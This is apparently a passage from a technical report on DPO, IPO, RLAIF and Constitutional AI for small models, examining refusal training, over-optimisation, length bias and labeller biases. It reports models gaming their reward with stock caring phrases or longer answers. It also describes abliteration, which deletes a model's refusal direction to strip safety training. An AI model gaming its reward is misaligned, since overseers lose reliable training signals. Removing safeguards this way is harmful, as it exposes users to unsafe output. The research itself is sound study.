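The effect depends strongly on how likely the rejected token was. In the email example, the model might open its answer with "Sure" (60%), "Sorry" (25%), "That" (14%) or "Absolutely" (1%). The table shows one step of size 1 against a harmful answer that begins with "Absolutely", and the same step against one that begins with "Sure":

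| First token | Before | After pushing down "Absolutely" | After pushing down "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 60% | 69% | 45% |
| Sorry | 25% | 20% | 36% |
| That | 14% | 10% | 18% |
| Absolutely | 1% | 0.2% | 1% |

In the first case, training against the harmful opening "Absolutely" lowers its probability by less than one percentage point. The probability of "Sure", the model's usual harmful opening, rises by nine points, and both refusals become less likely. In the second case, both refusals become more likely.

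Ren and Sutherland looked for this in Pythia models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models of 0.5 and 1.8 billion. They trained on 5,000 pairs each from Anthropic's data and UltraFeedback, and tracked the log-probabilities of many kinds of answer, including rephrasings of the preferred and rejected ones. All of these fell during DPO, and the probability moved to the tokens that were already most likely. The log-probability of a sequence made up of the model's most likely token at each position rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes, more than the preferred answer gained during SFT (−130 to −90).

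They chose each of those tokens given the preceding words of the preferred answer, so the sequence isn't text the model would write by itself. Eight passes is also far more than the usual single pass. Still, the result could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after preference training, since a model that grows more confident in its top choices is more likely to fall into a loop. More SFT before DPO made the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected answers fall further.

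*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for vision-language models. In these models, squeezing occurs when the rejected answer is an easy negative, one that the model already separates well from the preferred answer. DPO reduces the weight on such pairs, but often not enough. On this account, squeezing comes from the unregulated push against the rejected answer, not from preference training as such.

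One remedy is to sample the pairs from the policy itself, so that the rejected answers are ones the model is likely to write. But Razin and colleagues did this in the refusal experiment, and the refusal rate collapsed. A model that usually refuses will often produce two refusals, which are too similar, so its developers also need to filter the new pairs. Online training does not remove the problem in general either. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an online reinforcement learning method, and proposes a score to identify harmful tokens before each update.

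Ren and Sutherland propose another remedy for fixed data sets. They run SFT on both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected answers are no longer unlikely when DPO lowers their probability. With ChatGPT as judge, the resulting model beat the standard one in 47% of comparisons before DPO, 65% after two passes and 69% after four. With Claude as judge, the figures were 47%, 52% and 60%. For safety data, this method would first teach the model to write harmful answers, and a DPO stage that was too short or too weak might not undo that.

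### When more training makes the model worse

Over-optimisation means that a model gets better by the measure it trains on while its real quality declines. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this in RLHF. They let one reward model stand in for human judgement and used its labels to train a second, imperfect one. As the policy optimised the second model's score, the first model's score eventually suffered. For reinforcement learning, the curve was

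$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

with $a$ and $b$ fitted to the data. It peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero when $d$ is $e$ times larger, so all the improvement has gone by the time the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

DPO and IPO have no separate reward model to exploit, yet their win rates follow a curve similar to RLHF's. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and a third loss, SLiC, with seven values of $\beta$ for each and one pass over 92,000 pairs. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human ones for 256 held-out posts. With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The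 RLHF curve fitted these results well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well.

Runs with weak restraint did best after about a quarter of the data, then got worse as the KL divergence kept growing. At the batch size of 128, a quarter of the data is about 180 steps, and the learning rate was rising for the first 150. A developer who saves only the final model after one pass would miss the best version.

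IPO was less prone to over-optimisation and usually ended with a lower KL divergence for the same $\beta$. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model it showed little or none. This supports the theoretical case for a finite target, but the benefit was weakest where it would matter most for small models. The 1-billion-parameter model performed poorly with every loss, drifted much further from the reference model at the same settings and began to over-optimise almost at once. (Their version of IPO sets the target margin at $1/\beta$, twice the target in the standard formula with $\tau = \beta$, so a value of $\beta$ from this study doesn't carry over directly.)

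The evidence for these size effects comes from one family of models on one task. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues also found over-optimisation with DPO and SLiC in Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's dialogues, which suggests that it isn't limited to Pythia or summarisation. With only 256 posts, each win rate has a standard error of about three percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring points on the curves mean little.

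They also argue that a falling preferred answer is often a normal part of training. The reference model has usually learned from the preferred answers, so those answers are roughly what it would write itself. The policy's average log-ratio on such answers is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

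which starts at zero and can only go down. In their experiments, the win rate improved as this quantity fell, up to a point, and then declined. A moderate fall is therefore no reason to stop a run. It is no proof of safety either, because in the refusal experiment the answers also came from the starting model and the lost probability went to harmful ones. Only the model's own outputs can settle where it went.

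### Longer answers

Human and AI labellers often prefer longer answers, and DPO exaggerates this preference. According to *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), answers keep getting longer throughout DPO training, but their quality eventually stops improving. The implicit reward adds up a log-ratio for every token, so longer answers can easily gain more. If training raises each token's log-probability by 0.05, a 100-token answer gains 5 and a 10-token answer gains 0.5. IPO uses the same sum and has the same bias, although its target limits the total.

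Small models rely more on answer length. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues measured how much of the variation in DPO's implicit reward could be explained by length. Length explained far more in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the two larger models, and more when the restraint was tight. The researchers suggest that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to change, learns the simplest feature that separates good answers from bad ones.

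Length bias could work in reverse in safety data, since a refusal is usually shorter than a set of instructions. A small model might learn that short answers are better and become curt with harmless questions too. Long rejected answers also tend to have high CHES scores, because their sums of hidden states contain more terms. However, Razin and colleagues saw no displacement when they ran DPO on pairs of a human-labelled refusal and a human-labelled harmful answer, so the difference in content can outweigh the difference in length.

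Penalising length directly has mixed results. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, a length penalty improved the length-corrected win rate but did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changes how the loss calculates an answer's likelihood, to separate the preference for wordiness from the preference for content. It reports answers 10–40% shorter and better performance. A length penalty addresses only one shortcut, and training may still reinforce others.

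### What ranking accuracy leaves out

Training software commonly reports accuracy, the share of pairs with a positive margin, meaning that the implicit reward is higher for the preferred answer. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. At a margin of 1, the email pair is correct by the first measure and wrong by the second.

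Chen and colleagues found that DPO rarely corrects pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly. Razin and colleagues point out that this failure is distinct from displacement, in which the preferred answer becomes less likely during training. A policy can rank a pair correctly while both answers become very unlikely, or rank it wrongly while the preferred answer becomes more likely.

Neither implicit accuracy nor training loss is a good guide to the quality of the finished model, so developers can't rely on them to decide when to stop training. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found almost no relationship between implicit accuracy and win rate for DPO. For IPO they found a weak relationship, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Among models of the same size, higher accuracy did not mean better summaries. Sampling answers from saved checkpoints and judging them takes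 more work, but it measures what the model writes.

### Answers outside the data

Neither loss directly constrains the probability of answers that appear in no preference pair. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), by Xu and colleagues, gives an example with three possible answers. DPO can minimise its loss with a policy that gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.1, the rejected answer 0, and a third answer, absent from the data, 0.9. The reference model gives the third answer a probability of 0, so the KL penalty rules it out under PPO, which would give the preferred answer a probability of 1.

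The example overstates the contrast, because a real language model never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero. But neither the DPO loss nor the IPO loss constrains the third answer's probability. With $\tau = 0.1$ and a reference model that gives the first two answers equal probability, the IPO loss is zero whenever the first answer is about 148 times as likely as the second, whether the third has a probability of 1% or 99%.

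Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested whether training ends up at such policies. They used a small recurrent network that chose between three actions at each of several steps, gave it three demonstrations and then trained it on a single preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the pair at every $\beta$ they tried. The results varied a lot between runs, as expected when many policies minimise the same loss. One pair is an extreme case, but a language model's data are also sparse relative to the number of answers it could give.

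*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a condition for a DPO step to raise an answer's probability: the answer's true chance of winning a comparison must exceed the chance implied by the current model. An answer that never appears in the data has no comparisons to provide this signal. In a neural network, its probability can still change because it shares parameters with the answers that do appear, but there is no label to check whether the change was right.

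Online sampling is the best remedy for this failure, because any new kind of answer then appears among the samples, where a labeller can reject it. This only works if the labeller recognises the problem.

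## Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF)

In RLAIF, a language model labels the preference pairs. This does not fix the failures that DPO and IPO share, and it adds errors that tend to be more systematic than those of human labelers.

### From two answers to a preference probability

The policy first samples two answers to the same prompt. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) give the labeller an instruction, sometimes a few worked examples, the text with both answers numbered 1 and 2, and a closing phrase such as "Preferred Response=". They then take the probabilities the labeller assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token and rescale them to add up to 1.

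In the email example, suppose the refusal comes first and the instruction is to choose the less harmful answer. The labeller gives "1" a probability of 30% and "2" a probability of 20%, with the rest spread over other tokens. Rescaling these two probabilities to sum to 100% gives the refusal a preference probability of 60%.

This number depends partly on the order of the answers, so Lee and colleagues query the labeller again with the answers swapped and average the two results. If the refusal gets 90% when it comes second, the labeller is biased towards the second answer, and using the average of 75% largely removes that bias.

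Swapping can't recover information that the labeller never provided. If the refusal gets 4% in first place and 98% in second, the average is 51%, which is almost no preference at all. Small labellers do this often. Lee and colleagues tested three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 on pairs of summaries and counted how often the labeller chose the same position in both orders:

| Labeller | Same position chosen in both orders | Agreement with human preferences |
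|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L (largest) | 18% | 78.0% |
| PaLM 2 S | 21% | 73.8% |
| PaLM 2 XS (smallest) | 56% | 62.7% |

When swapping the two answers did not change which position a model chose, the smallest model chose the second position 99% of the time, while the largest usually chose the first. If averaging over both orders makes the labels on these pairs no better than chance, the smallest model must agree with people on about 79% of the remaining pairs, and the largest on about 84%. Most of the difference in their overall agreement with people would then come from position bias. A developer with a small labeller could therefore discard the pairs where swapping changes which answer the model prefers, but this would remove more than half the data.

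The wording of the prompt mattered less than the size of the labeller. Asking the labeller to write out its reasoning before choosing usually helped, but the best prompts raised its agreement with human annotators by less than two percentage points over the simplest one. Worked examples helped on the harmlessness task and slightly hurt results on the other two. People agreed with one another on 73–77% of the summary pairs, although the labeller was tested only on pairs where the human annotator was confident.

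### What developers do with the probability

The original form of RLAIF trains the reward model on these probabilities. The reward model learns from answers generated by the initial policy, so its scores become less reliable as the policy changes.

Direct RLAIF avoids this by querying the labeller during training. Lee and colleagues prompt it to rate each answer from 1 to 10, average the ten possible ratings weighted by their probabilities, and rescale the result to between −1 and 1 for use as the reward. If the answer is a refusal and the labeller assigns a probability of 30% to a rating of 7, 50% to 8 and 20% to 9, the average is 7.9 and the reward is about 0.53.

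Ratings and comparisons are not interchangeable. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that ratings of two answers disagreed with a direct ranking of them in 60% of comparisons, for both human and AI annotators. Switching from pairs to scores can therefore change which answers training rewards, even with the same labeller.

The third option is to pass the pairs to DPO or IPO. Developers usually round the labeller's probability to a single preferred response first, which discards useful information. The probability can instead be used like the divided vote in the earlier sections. If the labeller assigns 75% to the refusal, the best margin is about 11 for DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ and 2.5 for IPO with $\tau = 0.1$. Rounding 75% up to 100% makes the DPO margin infinite and raises the IPO margin to 5.

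Asking the same labeller repeatedly doesn't replace the probability. If the labeller always returns its most likely verdict, every identical query gives the same vote, and the pair looks unanimous. Even the probability reflects only one model's uncertainty, which may have little to do with how many people would disagree.

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo et al., 2024) moved the labelling into the training loop. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, the current policy generates two answers at each step, a language model picks the better one, and the policy trains on that pair with the DPO, IPO or SLiC loss. This provides labels for online training without a separate reward model. It also limits the damage from rounded labels, because once the policy stops producing some kind of answer, no new pairs make that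 kind of answer even less likely.

Online RLAIF needs a labeller running alongside training. One pass over 170,000 prompts, with each pair of responses labelled in both orders, takes 340,000 queries whether the method is online or offline. Offline labels can be reused across many training runs, while each online run needs new ones and must wait for them at every step.

### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced RLAIF in *Constitutional AI* as the second of two training stages. They wanted to train a model to decline harmful requests and explain why, without using any human labels for harmfulness. In place of those labels, they used a "constitution" of short written principles. One principle is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

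In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answers a harmful request. In one example, the user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then ask the same model to criticise its answer according to a principle. In this example, the critique is that using the app would invade the neighbour's privacy. They next ask the model to rewrite the answer, and the new version advises against the plan. They repeat the critique and revision four times, each time drawing a principle at random from a set of 16.

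This stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model learns to reproduce the revised answers with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The loss doesn't use the original harmful answers, although each could have formed a preference pair with its revision. The training data included about 731,000 revised answers, four for each of 182,831 harmful prompts, and about 271,000 helpful answers to ordinary prompts.

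The second stage is RLAIF. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and another language model chooses between them according to one of 16 principles, again drawn at random. The probabilities it assigns to the two answers serve as training targets for a preference model, the paper's name for a reward model. The preference model then provides the reward for training the fine-tuned model with reinforcement learning. The first stage makes this easier because the fine-tuned model already produces some good answers to reinforce.

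"Without human labels" applies only to harmfulness. The preference model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and the model that wrote the critiques had already been trained with RLHF, which also uses human labels.

The second stage worked much better with probabilities than with rounded labels, and Bai and colleagues suspect this is because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated. They were less well calibrated when the labeller wrote out its reasoning first, since it usually named its choice in the reasoning and then gave that choice nearly 100%. Limiting these probabilities to between 40% and 60% gave better results. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this caps the target difference in reward for any pair at $\log 1.5$, about 0.41. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the probability of the refusal in the email example could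 still rise by a factor of about 58 relative to that of the harmful answer. Without the cap, a label of 99% would allow a factor of about $10^{20}$.

Crowdworkers compared 52-billion-parameter models and judged the constitutional ones more harmless than those trained with human harmfulness labels. But the AI and human labels rewarded different behavior. The crowdworkers in this test were told to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one. The human labels were collected earlier, without that instruction, and Bai and colleagues say those labels probably rewarded evasiveness. The comparison therefore doesn't show that AI labels are better than human labels collected under the same instructions.

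Too much training in the second stage made the model harsh, or led it to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to harmful prompts. This is over-optimisation of the kind seen in RLHF. Under a principle that favours a caring tone, any answer with a caring sentence scores slightly higher, so the policy learns to add one everywhere.

In the first stage, when Bai and colleagues asked for a revision without a critique, large models did almost as well, but smaller ones produced more harmful revisions. Writing the critique first seems to help models that can't do both steps at once.

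### Does the labeller have to be larger than the policy?

Lee and colleagues directly compared human and AI labels, which *Constitutional AI* had not done. They trained one version of PaLM 2 XS, the smallest model in their tests, with human labels and another with labels from PaLM 2 L. Google has not disclosed the models' parameter counts, so it is uncertain whether XS is small by the standard used here. For summaries, people preferred the RLAIF model to the SFT model 71% of the time, and the RLHF model to the SFT model 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. The differences between RLAIF and RLHF were not statistically significant.

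Human raters judged 88% of RLAIF's answers harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for SFT. However, they rated only harmfulness, so a model that declined every request would have scored 100%. RLAIF's higher score could therefore reflect better judgement, more frequent refusal, or both.

The most relevant experiment for small models used PaLM 2 XS as the labeller too. People preferred the resulting summaries to those of the SFT model 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the larger labeller, but the difference was not significant ($p = 0.07$). With direct RLAIF, the same small labeller reached 74%. On helpful dialogue, direct RLAIF used exactly the same model as labeller and starting policy, and people preferred the trained version 66% of the time.

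Surprisingly, a labeller with 62.7% agreement did nearly as well as one with 78%. This may be partly because training averages over thousands of pairs, which cancels out the labeller's mistakes if they are mostly random. The swapped queries make the mistakes more likely to be random, because they turn a strong position bias into near-ties. A reward model fitted to the small labeller's labels agreed with people on 66.4% of held-out pairs, slightly more than the labeller itself, although the two figures come from different test sets.

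These results are encouraging for self-improvement but limited for safety, because Lee and colleagues used the small labeller only for summaries and helpfulness. The harmlessness result depended on PaLM 2 L, so the study does not show whether a small model can label its own refusals well enough.

### Would SFT on the labeller's answers do as well?

A model that is good enough to judge answers can usually write them too, so a developer could fine-tune on its answers instead. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tested this alternative in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. They noticed that many popular recipes took their SFT answers from GPT-3.5 and their preference labels from the stronger GPT-4, so a gain from the preference stage might come from using a better model rather than from learning through comparisons.

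Each recipe used the same prompts and was applied to several base models, all with at least 7 billion parameters. The SFT models trained on answers to all the prompts. The RLAIF models trained with SFT on 10% of the prompts and with DPO on the rest, with GPT-4 or Claude as the labeller. Each DPO pair contained one answer from the teacher and one from the fine-tuned model, because this gave better results than two answers from the model.

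With GPT-3.5 as the teacher, adding AI feedback after SFT raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points for some base models. But SFT alone on GPT-4's answers did as well or better for every base model, and adding GPT-4 feedback afterwards brought no significant further gain. Sharma and colleagues conclude that RLAIF clearly beats SFT only when the base model is strong enough and the labeller is more capable than the teacher.

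The evaluation has biases both for and against RLAIF. GPT-4 labelled the preference data and also judged the finished models, which favours RLAIF because DPO trains directly on that judge's preferences. However, GPT-4 may give higher scores to answers in its own style, which would help the models that learned to imitate it. Without human judges, it is hard to tell which effect was larger.

Both conditions matter for small models. Llama 7B, one of the smallest models in the study, gained far less than the others from GPT-4's feedback, which suggests that models below 4 billion parameters could gain even less. Generating an answer can also be cheaper than comparing two, since the labeller must read both. For a developer with access to a strong model, SFT on its answers is therefore the obvious baseline for RLAIF experiments. However, the experiments measured how well models follow instructions,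 and comparisons may be more useful for refusals, where the rejected answer shows what to avoid.

### When a small model criticises itself

Constitutional AI can need less outside help than ordinary SFT, because the model writes its own training answers. Whether this works depends on how well the model criticises and rewrites those answers.

*Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) tried the recipe on Llama 3-8B, which is twice this report's size limit. Zhang first trained the model to follow instructions, using the public data set Alpaca-GPT4. The model then criticised and revised its answers to harmful prompts from Anthropic's collection, and Zhang fine-tuned it on 10,000 of the revised conversations. In the second stage, the model wrote two answers to each prompt and GPT-4o chose the less harmful one. Zhang then trained the model on 5,000 of these pairs, using DPO instead of PPO.

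Only the first stage uses self-criticism. A much stronger model labels the data in the second, so the method combines self-revision with ordinary AI labelling under the DPO loss.

The study reports 40% more harmlessness and 9% less helpfulness, both relative changes measured on different tests:

| Measure | Before constitutional training | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful prompts | 71% | 42% | −40.8% |
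| MT-Bench, average score | 6.05 | 5.46 | −9.8% |
| MT-Bench, first turn | 6.84 | 6.63 | −3.2% |
| MT-Bench, second turn | 5.28 | 4.28 | −18.9% |

The attack success rate fell by 29 percentage points, but the final model still complied with 42% of the harmful prompts. The abstract attributes the attack success rate to MT-Bench, which measures conversation quality, but the results section attributes it to HEx-PHI. Zhang suggests that helpfulness fell because the model declined some toxic questions. That would not explain why nearly all the loss was in the second turn of the conversation, where the model continues from its own first answer.

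The baseline was trained with neither SFT on revised answers nor DPO, so the table doesn't separate their effects. All 29 points could come from SFT, in which case the experiment would support SFT more than RLAIF.

The collapsed model repeated closing sentences, such as several versions of "Have a great day!" at the end of one answer. Zhang traced this to repeated emojis in the revised answers from the first stage. DPO may then have made the repetition worse, since Ren and Sutherland found that it concentrates probability on tokens that are already likely. The immediate cause was still noisy SFT data, which a simple filter could have removed.

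Zhang concludes that self-improvement, like mathematical ability, emerges only in larger models. The evidence, a single case of repeated emojis, is too weak to establish a size threshold. The study trained only one model and compared it with the 52-billion-parameter original, which also used different data, a different labeller and a different algorithm.

One of Zhang's examples also shows a problem with AI labels. A user asks about the most effective bank robbers. One answer declines on the grounds that the question would need "an immense amount of research", and the other explains that robbery is a serious crime. GPT-4o prefers the first. The principle for this pair covers toxicity, racism, sexism and social bias, and neither answer contains any. The labeller still has to choose, and here it rewards a false excuse like those in Anthropic's human-labelled data.

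Chacón Menke and Phan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested self-criticism without training in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5, and a version of Llama 3.1 that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They used abliteration, which deletes a single direction in the model's internal activations that controls refusal, to remove existing safety training. Each model then answered 90 harmful prompts from HarmBench, criticised its answers and rewrote them.

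The two Llama-based models became much safer, and the reasoning model removed all harmful content in several categories. Gemma and Qwen improved little. They usually failed to identify the answer as harmful, and some of their critiques included ways to make it more effective. When Llama 3.1 failed, it often identified the harm but added a warning instead of removing the dangerous content.

If a developer used such revisions for SFT, the model would learn from the failures too. The cross-entropy loss would train it to write more answers that give instructions followed by a warning. Filtering the revisions with another model would help, but the safety of the result would then depend on the filter.

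Chacón Menke and Phan attribute the differences partly to model architecture, but abliteration may have caused some of them. On a test of everyday moral judgements, abliteration lowered Qwen's score from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to chance, but lowered Llama 3.1's by less than one point. The abliterated Qwen nearly always answered "no" when asked whether something was wrong. It still did well on multiple-choice safety questions, so it may have kept the relevant knowledge but lost the ability to apply it in open-ended criticism. Qwen might criticise itself much better without abliteration.

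### When another small model supplies the labels

A small policy can also learn from a labeller that is even smaller. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) train a weak model on some human comparisons, then use it to label the rest. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) also weight each comparison by the labeller's confidence.

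Their labellers are OPT-125M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, each with an added layer that outputs a single score. They train these on 30% of the human-labelled pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. The labeller then scores both answers in each remaining pair, and the higher score determines the preferred one. If the scores differ by $\Delta$, the pair's loss is multiplied by

$$C = 2\sigma(\Delta) - 1$$

A difference of 2 gives a weight of about 0.76, and a difference of 0.2 gives about 0.10, so doubtful pairs have little influence on training. But the weight only scales the loss and doesn't move its minimum. For an isolated pair, the optimal margin is still infinite under DPO and $1/(2\tau)$ under IPO, however unsure the labeller was. Using $\sigma(\Delta)$ as a soft label would lower the optimal margin.

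The policies included four models of 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. The table gives their results with DPO on Anthropic's dialogues, as the percentage of prompts for which a separate reward model scored the trained policy's answer above that of the SFT model:

| Policy | Human labels | Tao and Li's method | Confidence-weighted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 71.5 | 66.7 | 69.9 |
| OPT-2.7B | 55.1 | 58.5 | 60.3 |
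| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53.4 | 55.8 | 63.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66.0 | 63.3 | 73.3 |

Confidence-weighted labels gave better results than human labels on the same pairs for three of the four policies. On summaries of Reddit posts, they did so for all four, by 6 to 9 points. When Afzali and colleagues ran OPT-1.3B on only the harmlessness dialogues, the weighted method scored 72.9, compared with 69.2 for a policy trained on every available human label.

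They trained IPO policies only at 13 and 14 billion parameters. Weighting also helped IPO, with average gains over human labels of 2.6 points for Qwen2.5-14B and 3.2 points for OPT-13B.

These comparisons should be read with caution because each result comes from one run, and a reward model scored the answers, so the table doesn't measure human preference or refusal rates. The policies also had different starting points. Those in the human-label column started from SFT on answers that people preferred, and the others from SFT on answers that the weak labeller preferred. If each score is relative to the policy's own starting point, a policy with a weaker starting point can more easily score high.

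On Anthropic's dialogues, OPT-125M trained by Tao and Li's method matched the human labels only 52.1% of the time, barely above chance. Yet OPT-2.7B scored higher with that method's labels than with human ones. Either the human labels are very poor, or the score reflects something other than learning human preferences.

The newer labellers reached 63.8% on the same dialogues, so their advantage over Tao and Li's method comes from better labels as well as weighting. A separate test with a 7-billion-parameter policy isolates the effect of weighting more clearly. When the researchers replaced $C$ with $\sigma(\Delta)$, which never drops below 0.5 and so treats pairs more equally, the score on Anthropic's dialogues fell from 75.2 to 70.1.

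This method is also AI feedback only in a loose sense, because the preferences still come from people. The labeller is a small reward model trained on roughly 50,000 human comparisons, so a developer with no human labels can't use the method as described. However, the study suggests that a labeller with 125 million parameters can be useful once trained for the task, although a model many times larger may struggle to compare two answers reliably without that training.

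Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment also used AI feedback on a model with fewer than 4 billion parameters, because a judge model and a reward model labelled Gemma-2B-IT's own answers. The refusal rate fell largely because most pairs compared two refusals. Even with a good labeller, the developer therefore has to check that the pairs contain a useful contrast.

### Consistent labels and biased labellers

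Human labels are noisy because people disagree, get tired and misread. A model's labels are more consistent, but they repeat the same mistakes. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as the reverse.

Suppose 80% of people would prefer the refusal to the harmful answer. A labeller that matches their preferences but flips 20% of its labels at random would prefer the refusal 68% of the time, so the majority label over many similar pairs would still be right. A labeller that always prefers the longer answer would choose the harmful one every time, because it is longer. Collecting more labels reduces the effect of random errors but makes the result of the length bias look more certain.

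A bias too weak to notice in the labels can strongly affect the policy. Suppose the labeller's score for an answer is the true reward plus 0.002 for every token. The bias then gives a 100-token answer with harmful instructions 0.18 more than a 10-token refusal. If the two answers have equal true rewards, the labeller prefers the harmful one about 54.5% of the time, a shift from 50% that an audit of a few hundred labels could easily miss. The optimal policy under RLHF divides rewards by $\beta$ before exponentiating them, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the bias multiplies the odds of the harmful answer by $e^{1.8}$, about 6.

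*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists three known biases in AI labellers: towards longer answers, towards answers from models similar to the labeller, and towards the answer shown first. Developers can address the last by querying the labeller again with the answers in the opposite order. This doesn't remove the other two biases, because swapping the answers changes neither their length nor which model wrote them.

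Length bias may have affected the summaries in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. Summaries from the RLAIF policy averaged 164 characters and those from the RLHF policy 161, compared with 132 for SFT, so the length bias here was probably not specific to AI labels. Both policies still beat SFT after Lee and colleagues corrected for length.

Self-preference matters most when the pairs contain answers from several models. If GPT-4 labels a data set that includes its own answers, those answers may win partly because of their style, which the small policy then learns to imitate. When a model labels two of its own answers, neither has an obvious advantage of this kind, but the model might still favour the more typical one, which would make the policy less varied without making it better. Lambert notes that the same set-up can also be used to evaluate the finished policy. If a developer uses the same labeller for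 this, the bias is hard to detect because both stages reward the same features.

Adding a few human labels to a large AI-labelled set doesn't generally remove the bias, because the AI labels outnumber them. Xia and colleagues use the human-labelled pairs to estimate the bias instead. They have the AI labeller judge these pairs too, and subtract the difference between the two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DDPO}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{AI pairs}}\ell(\text{AI label}) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human pairs}} w\,\big[\ell(\text{AI label}) - \ell(\text{human label})\big]$$

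Here $\ell$ is the DPO loss for one pair, $N$ and $n$ are the numbers of AI-labelled and human-labelled pairs, and $w$ corrects for differences between the models that wrote the two sets of answers. If the two labels for a pair agree, the bracket is zero. If they disagree, it equals $\beta m$, where $m$ is the margin in favour of the answer the person preferred. The correction then pushes that margin up at a constant rate.

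Because this push is constant, the corrected loss has no minimum for an isolated pair. Like robust DPO, the method removes a bias in the labels but worsens the problem that the margin has no limit. The weights can also become extreme. If the two sources' log-probabilities differ by 5 for each answer in a pair, $w$ is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and that pair dominates the correction.

Xia and colleagues also derive a version for IPO, which corrects the estimated win rate and keeps an explicit KL penalty. They report that both methods perform almost as well as training on human labels alone in tests on sentiment, summaries and short dialogues. Both need people to judge answers similar to those the policy writes. A safety project would therefore have to pay people to compare at least some refusals and harmful answers, including the borderline cases where the AI labeller is most likely to be wrong.

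## Comparisons on general tasks in small models

A program can mark arithmetic problems and multiple-choice questions, so researchers can cheaply compare many training methods on them. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, which cost roughly $700 in computing time. The main comparison covers eight methods, including SFT, DPO and IPO. The study is a single-author preprint and does not test safety.

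### One recipe at four model sizes

Li wrote a framework, OXRL, so that all the methods use the same code to load the model, order the data and update the weights. Every run started from the Instruct version of Qwen 2.5, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions. Li trained the models on GSM8K, a collection of arithmetic word problems, and evaluated them on its 1,319 test problems.

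SFT used the solutions that come with GSM8K, while the preference methods used pairs of answers that the model itself had generated. All the methods used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and at most 1,200 updates. DPO used $\beta = 0.1$, and IPO used $\tau = 0.1$, which set its target margin to 5.

The table gives the percentage of test problems solved. KTO learns from single answers labelled good or bad. SimPO is a version of DPO that averages log-probabilities over tokens and has no reference model. SGRPO, a form of the online reinforcement learning method GRPO, samples four answers to each problem.

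| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | not run | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | not run | not run |

Li concludes that the ranking of methods reverses between 3 and 7 billion parameters and that changes to DPO's loss bring almost no benefit. The practical advice is to choose SFT over offline preference methods for models with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer.

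At 0.5 billion parameters, SFT, DPO and IPO are practically tied. IPO leads by seven of the 1,319 test problems, or about 0.5 percentage points, which is less than the 1.3-point standard error due to the limited number of problems.

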